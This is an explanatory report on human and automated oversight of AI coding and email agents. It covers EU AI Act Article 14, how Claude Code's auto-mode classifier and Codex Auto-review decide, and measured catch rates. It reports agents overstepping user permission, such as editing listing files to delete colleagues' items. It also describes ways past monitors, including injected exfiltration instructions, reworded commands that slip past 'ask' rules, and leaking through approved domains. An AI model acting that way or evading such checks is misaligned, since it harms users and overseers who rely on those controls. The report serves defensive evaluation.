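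None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One reason for the postponement is that the technical standards providers would follow to comply are late.

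Article 14 sets no measured standard of effectiveness, such as a minimum catch rate, a limit on requests per hour or a test that reviewers must pass. A provider could argue that a clear warning about automation bias meets the awareness duty, although telling people to verify an aid's instructions made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulations. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The two-person rule is more concrete, and the word "separately" helps, but the rule sets only the number of people, with no minimum for how many false matches they must catch.

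Article 14's strongest requirements cover the reviewer's knowledge and power to intervene. It doesn't require the reviewer's screen to be built from the actual tool call, or each approval to be tied to one action. The stop button is also little help when an email sends in under a second. A company whose agent sends messages has to add the screen and approval requirements itself.

### Checking a "send" button

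Suppose the finance manager's agent drafts an email with an attachment and shows her a "Send" button. Her company can check the button against the six conditions:

1. **Trigger:** Tell the agent in plain words to send a test message without asking. The software should still stop and ask.
2. **Display:** Compare the screen with the logged tool call. It should list every recipient, including blind copies, with the full text and the attachment itself.
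3. **Validity:** Change the recipient or the file after she has pressed the button. The software should ask again.
4. **Person:** List everything the agent can read and operate. The button, and any code that confirms it, should be out of its reach.
5. **Ability to refuse:** Plant some harmful drafts on a normal working day. She should refuse them clearly more often than harmless ones, and nothing should go out if she doesn't answer.
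6. **Combined effect:** Have the agent build an attachment from a confidential file and give it a dull name. The screen should say where the contents came from.

If the button fails the first, third or fourth check, it adds 0 to every path that ends in sending. If it fails only the last check, it can still count on the path where a false invoice is written in the body of the email, because she can read the whole attack there. It still adds 0 to the path that leaks a contract under another file name.

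## Can an automated reviewer stand in for the person?

The path count is 0 when Claude Code runs in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions, and 1 when a user answers every prompt. Yet in Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. The path count correctly records who decides, so a company has to report the classifier's protection separately. How much credit to give the classifier depends on which actions reach it, what information it has and what kind of harm it has to recognise.

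### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's current documentation, sets out a fixed order. The first step that applies to a tool call settles it.

1. **Rules.** Claude Code checks the rules that the user or the company has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule, such as one for running tests, lets the call through.
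2. **Exempt actions.** Claude Code runs read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder without a check. The exceptions include certain protected files.
3. **The classifier.** Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model, by default Claude Sonnet 5.
4. **After a block.** Claude receives the reason, then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

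The classifier receives the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic leaves out Claude's commentary because it could contain arguments for a bad action. It also leaves out the results of tool calls because an attacker's text enters through them. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to post the agent's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file's contents, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for secrets to be sent to that address.

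The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts. If Claude cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked it up or invented it.

Anthropic described the classifier in March 2026 as having two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. The second is slower and reasons about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

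The classifier's rules have four levels, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. "Hard deny" rules block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending the user's code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. "Soft deny" rules cover many other risks, such as running code straight from the internet, deploying to production, and force-pushing, which overwrites a shared project's history. Listed exceptions override the soft rules, and so does a user message that names the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" is too general to do so.

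All these rules are ordinary sentences that a model interprets, so even a hard rule works only if the classifier recognises what the command does. In the March tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

A user can also type a restriction such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction too. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

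A separate probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before Claude reads them. When something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to Claude's context but leaves the text in place. To succeed, an attacker has to persuade Claude despite any warning and then get the resulting tool call past a classifier whose input excludes the attacker's text.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. An unattended run usually has nobody to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at the limit, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. The limit therefore no longer stops an unattended agent that is following an injected instruction.

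### How Codex's automatic review differs

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent works inside the sandbox without review, and a second agent judges only its requests to cross the boundary. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's documentation.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
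| What the reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls, the instruction file | User messages, tool calls, tool results, the agent's visible updates |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, then the current turn ends |
| How a user overrides a block | By naming the exact action, except for hard rules | By approving that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

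The Codex reviewer receives tool results, so it can check where a job number came from, but it may also read the attacker's text. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists how much context to provide among the open problems in building such a reviewer, because too little leads to bad decisions and more increases exposure to injections.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval, went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

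In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its task. It refused 99.3% of injection cases that ended in running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. OpenAI says many of the additional misses were too minor to block, and that its researchers often agreed. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

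### Evidence from real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic compared real manual and auto-mode Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still opt-in. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleted rows in a production database. Harm of at least that severity, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

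Both percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions, and the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions. The percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic reports neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total for each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the grading model agreed with human graders. The result fits the experiment with paid testers, but it is weaker evidence.

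Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, put synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks Anthropic had not had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

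The miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may be slightly too low, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss about 7.8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%). These figures come from Anthropic, and Apollo's own account includes no miss rates.

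Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test each model on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or phished for passwords. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand.

| Model | Automated reviewer on | No reviewer and no prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0.09% on average for Anthropic's latest models |
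| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The right-hand column matters most for judging the reviewers. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without any classifier, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is good evidence that these models are hard to hijack with these attacks, but it gives little information about the classifier's catch rate. For Codex, successful attacks fell 69%, from 137 to 42. The reviewer doesn't account for that whole drop, because Codex's Full Access mode also removes the sandbox.

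With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% if all the attempts were independent (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). If the ten runs of each scenario always turned out alike, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the model in use. The test also left out the safeguards in each vendor's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

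In August 2026 a researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode, as Willison (2026) relates.

### Why one test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent received 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old files or code branches, or restart services. The requests contained no attack and had legitimate purposes, but each left some doubt about how far the agent could go, and the right items were next to very similar ones that it wasn't supposed to touch. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where a colleague's job had nearly the same name.

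The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A model compared each with a list of permitted targets, and a human checker agreed with the model on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| | Exceeded the user's permission | Within the user's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Never reached the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 excessive actions, or 81.0%. More than a third of these were file edits, which skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the file that listed the objects. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review and reverse them later, but that reasoning fails if changing the file has an immediate effect. The files in the test stood in for real systems, whereas editing a local list wouldn't usually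 delete anything from cloud storage. Some companies do control their infrastructure through files like these, though.

The exemption is only part of the explanation, because the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 excessive actions that reached it (70.3%). Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for overstepping, and much of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the right decision depended on exactly which items belonged to the user. The classifier often couldn't determine this because the information was in tool results, which it doesn't receive. Ji and colleagues stress that the two rates aren't comparable and that theirs shouldn't be applied to ordinary use.

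Anthropic's sample has the opposite limitation. It contains nine misses in 52 cases (17%), which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and it couldn't include cases that nobody noticed.

Both studies found the classifier weak in the same area. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Ji and colleagues found that it responded more to the size of an action than to whose property was affected. It missed 94.4% of excessive actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain part of that gap.

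Auto mode also helped little on these tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate actions it judged.

Anthropic has changed auto mode a good deal since April. Its list of blocked actions now includes commands on a shared computing cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. The classifier still doesn't check edits in the project folder when Claude makes them, but it checks some dangerous ones later, when Claude commits or publishes them. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the current version. The test also had no human participants, so it can't show whether a user answering prompts would have done better.

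### Must a person take part?

Wang and colleagues, whose survey of 21 agent systems appeared before most of this evidence, argue that no technical advance can remove people from these decisions. Their case rests mainly on three claims about automated reviewers:

- Only the user knows what the user wants, and some of it is never written down. Two people can type the same request and need different results.
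- The request is an imprecise standard. "Fix this bug" doesn't settle which files the agent may change, and "read the file and follow its instructions" authorises whatever an attacker has put in the file.
- A model that guards another model has the same weakness. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer.

Wang and colleagues expect better models to reduce errors, but think the missing context and circular dependence would remain however capable models become.

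The evidence since then mostly supports the claim about intent. The classifier's typical mistake is to misjudge consent, and it cannot infer that a job belongs to a colleague if that information appears in neither the user's messages nor the tool calls. However, some of that information was available in the test environment, so a reviewer with a trustworthy list of who owns each job could have avoided many of the mistakes without asking anyone. The user is needed only for information that isn't recorded anywhere.

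An approval prompt doesn't necessarily get the user's intent across either. The user may know what she wants and still click "approve" without reading. Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Wang and colleagues accept that current prompts work badly, and propose asking people to resolve ambiguities before the agent starts. They cite an experiment in which such interaction improved agents' success on software tasks by up to 74%. Resolving ambiguities first would help with the stale job, but like approving a plan before the agent has read anything, it wouldn't count as a human checkpoint.

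A classifier can recognize many attacks without knowing much about what the user intends. For example, hardly any developer wants to send access keys to a stranger, so the classifier can refuse to allow it. The finance manager's case is harder because she regularly sends contracts to outside lawyers and suppliers. An injected request to send one to a new address can look exactly like her ordinary work, and only she may know that she has no such supplier.

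Vague wording mattered less than expected. Ji and colleagues varied how explicitly the user phrased the request and found no clear trend in the miss rate, which was 80.8% for the most explicit wording, 87.8% for the vaguest, and lower in between. Their test was too small to settle the point, but explicit prompts should have helped much more if imprecise wording were the main problem. The file edits and the missing ownership information affected both explicit and vague prompts.

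The claim about circular dependence holds only in part. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read tool results, so an attacker can't address it directly and has to work through the commands Claude writes. Better design can therefore reduce the reviewer's exposure to attack, which Wang and colleagues describe as structural, but OpenAI's testers and the August report showed that design can't eliminate it. People can be attacked too, and a manager who reads only the agent's description of an action is about as exposed as a reviewing model that reads the attacker's text.

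Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice, which has since moved towards automated review, and the reliability of direct instructions. A rule that allows reading only in one folder leaves nothing to infer, and software can check it the same way every time. This is a good argument, but it favours rules that people set in advance over approvals during the work. They count writing such rules as "human participation", so a company could meet that standard with no human checkpoint on any path.

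### Rules that make approval unnecessary

A fixed rule is a limit that ordinary software enforces without asking a person or a model. If an agent can't send data out, no one has to approve sending, and an injected instruction to upload a contract fails. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's network access is off by default, and on a user's own machine the operating system enforces the sandbox. Claude Code's sandboxed commands also have no network access by default. When a command needs a particular site, Claude has to name it, and in auto mode the classifier judges the site together with the command.

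Companies should prefer limits on what an agent can reach to lists of phrases it may not use, because a reworded command can get past a list. Claude Code's deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permissions, but such rules match a command as Claude wrote it. Anthropic warns that an "ask" rule for commands beginning "git push" won't match a push with an extra option before the word "push". No prompt then appears, and a checkpoint that looked like a 1 is actually a 0. A block on network access doesn't have this problem, because rewording a command doesn't open a connection.

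Many sensible restrictions can't become fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked for built-in controls that could enforce the security rules developers write in plain language for Claude Code. An automated count found a match for 16.6% of the rules. When two people labelled a sample, they confirmed only about a third of the automated matches, which would reduce the figure to roughly 6%. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects.

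Fixed rules can also fail because of what they allow. EchoLeak, for example, got data out through a domain that Microsoft had approved. A tester therefore has to try to send data out through each allowed destination before recording the path as closed.

An email agent needs to be able to send email, but some of its jobs don't require it. The nightly filing job in the earlier example only has to read mail and move files, so the company can remove the tools for sending email and opening web pages. This closes the path without waking anyone to approve actions. That leaves the daytime messages to new outside addresses for the finance manager to review, since she knows her suppliers. An automated reviewer can check the messages she doesn't see, and can also check the ones she reviews before she reads them.

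### Recording reviewers and rules separately

The number of people an automated reviewer is equivalent to depends almost entirely on the test, so a combined score would mean very little. At a human catch rate of 13.6%, a classifier that catches 89% is equivalent to slightly more than 15 independent approvals. But on the requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, an earlier version caught 19%, which is equivalent to between one and two approvals.

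Automated reviewers also fail differently from people. A tired manager's mistake affects one request, while text that gets past a classifier may work at every company that uses the same version. The classifier doesn't get tired, but an update can suddenly raise or lower its catch rate.

A deployment report should therefore keep three columns for each attack path. Suppose the company plants harmful requests on the paths where a person or a reviewer decides, and tries to break the fixed rules:

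| Path | Informed human decisions | Automated reviewer | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email leads the nightly job to send files out | 0 | None | No sending tools or web access; all 12 attempts to get data out failed |
| An email leads the agent to send a contract to a new address | 1; she refused 9 of 30 | Blocked 21 of 30 | None |
| An email leads the agent to send a contract to an established supplier's hijacked account | 0 | Blocked 4 of 30 | Recipient must be on the supplier list, which doesn't stop this attack |

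The figures are invented, but they show why the columns should be kept separate. The nightly job has no human checkpoint, yet it is the safest of the three because the rule closes the path, so its path count is recorded as "no path". The third path also has no human checkpoint, but it is fully open. A reader who saw only the zero for human checkpoints in each case couldn't distinguish the two.

The reviewer's entry needs a few details. The catch rate has to cover every harmful action on the path, including those that skip the reviewer:

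overall catch rate = share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer × catch rate among those

In the test by Ji and colleagues, 64% of the excessive actions reached the classifier, which blocked 30% of those, or 19% of all excessive actions. The company should also report how many harmless actions the reviewer blocks, since a reviewer that blocks everything has a perfect catch rate. It should state which version it tested and when, and repeat the test after each update.

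A reviewer that calls in the user only after a block, as auto mode does, doesn't increase the number of human checkpoints. An "ask" rule that covers every way of sending adds one, because Claude Code then stops for the user's decision regardless of what the classifier would have decided.
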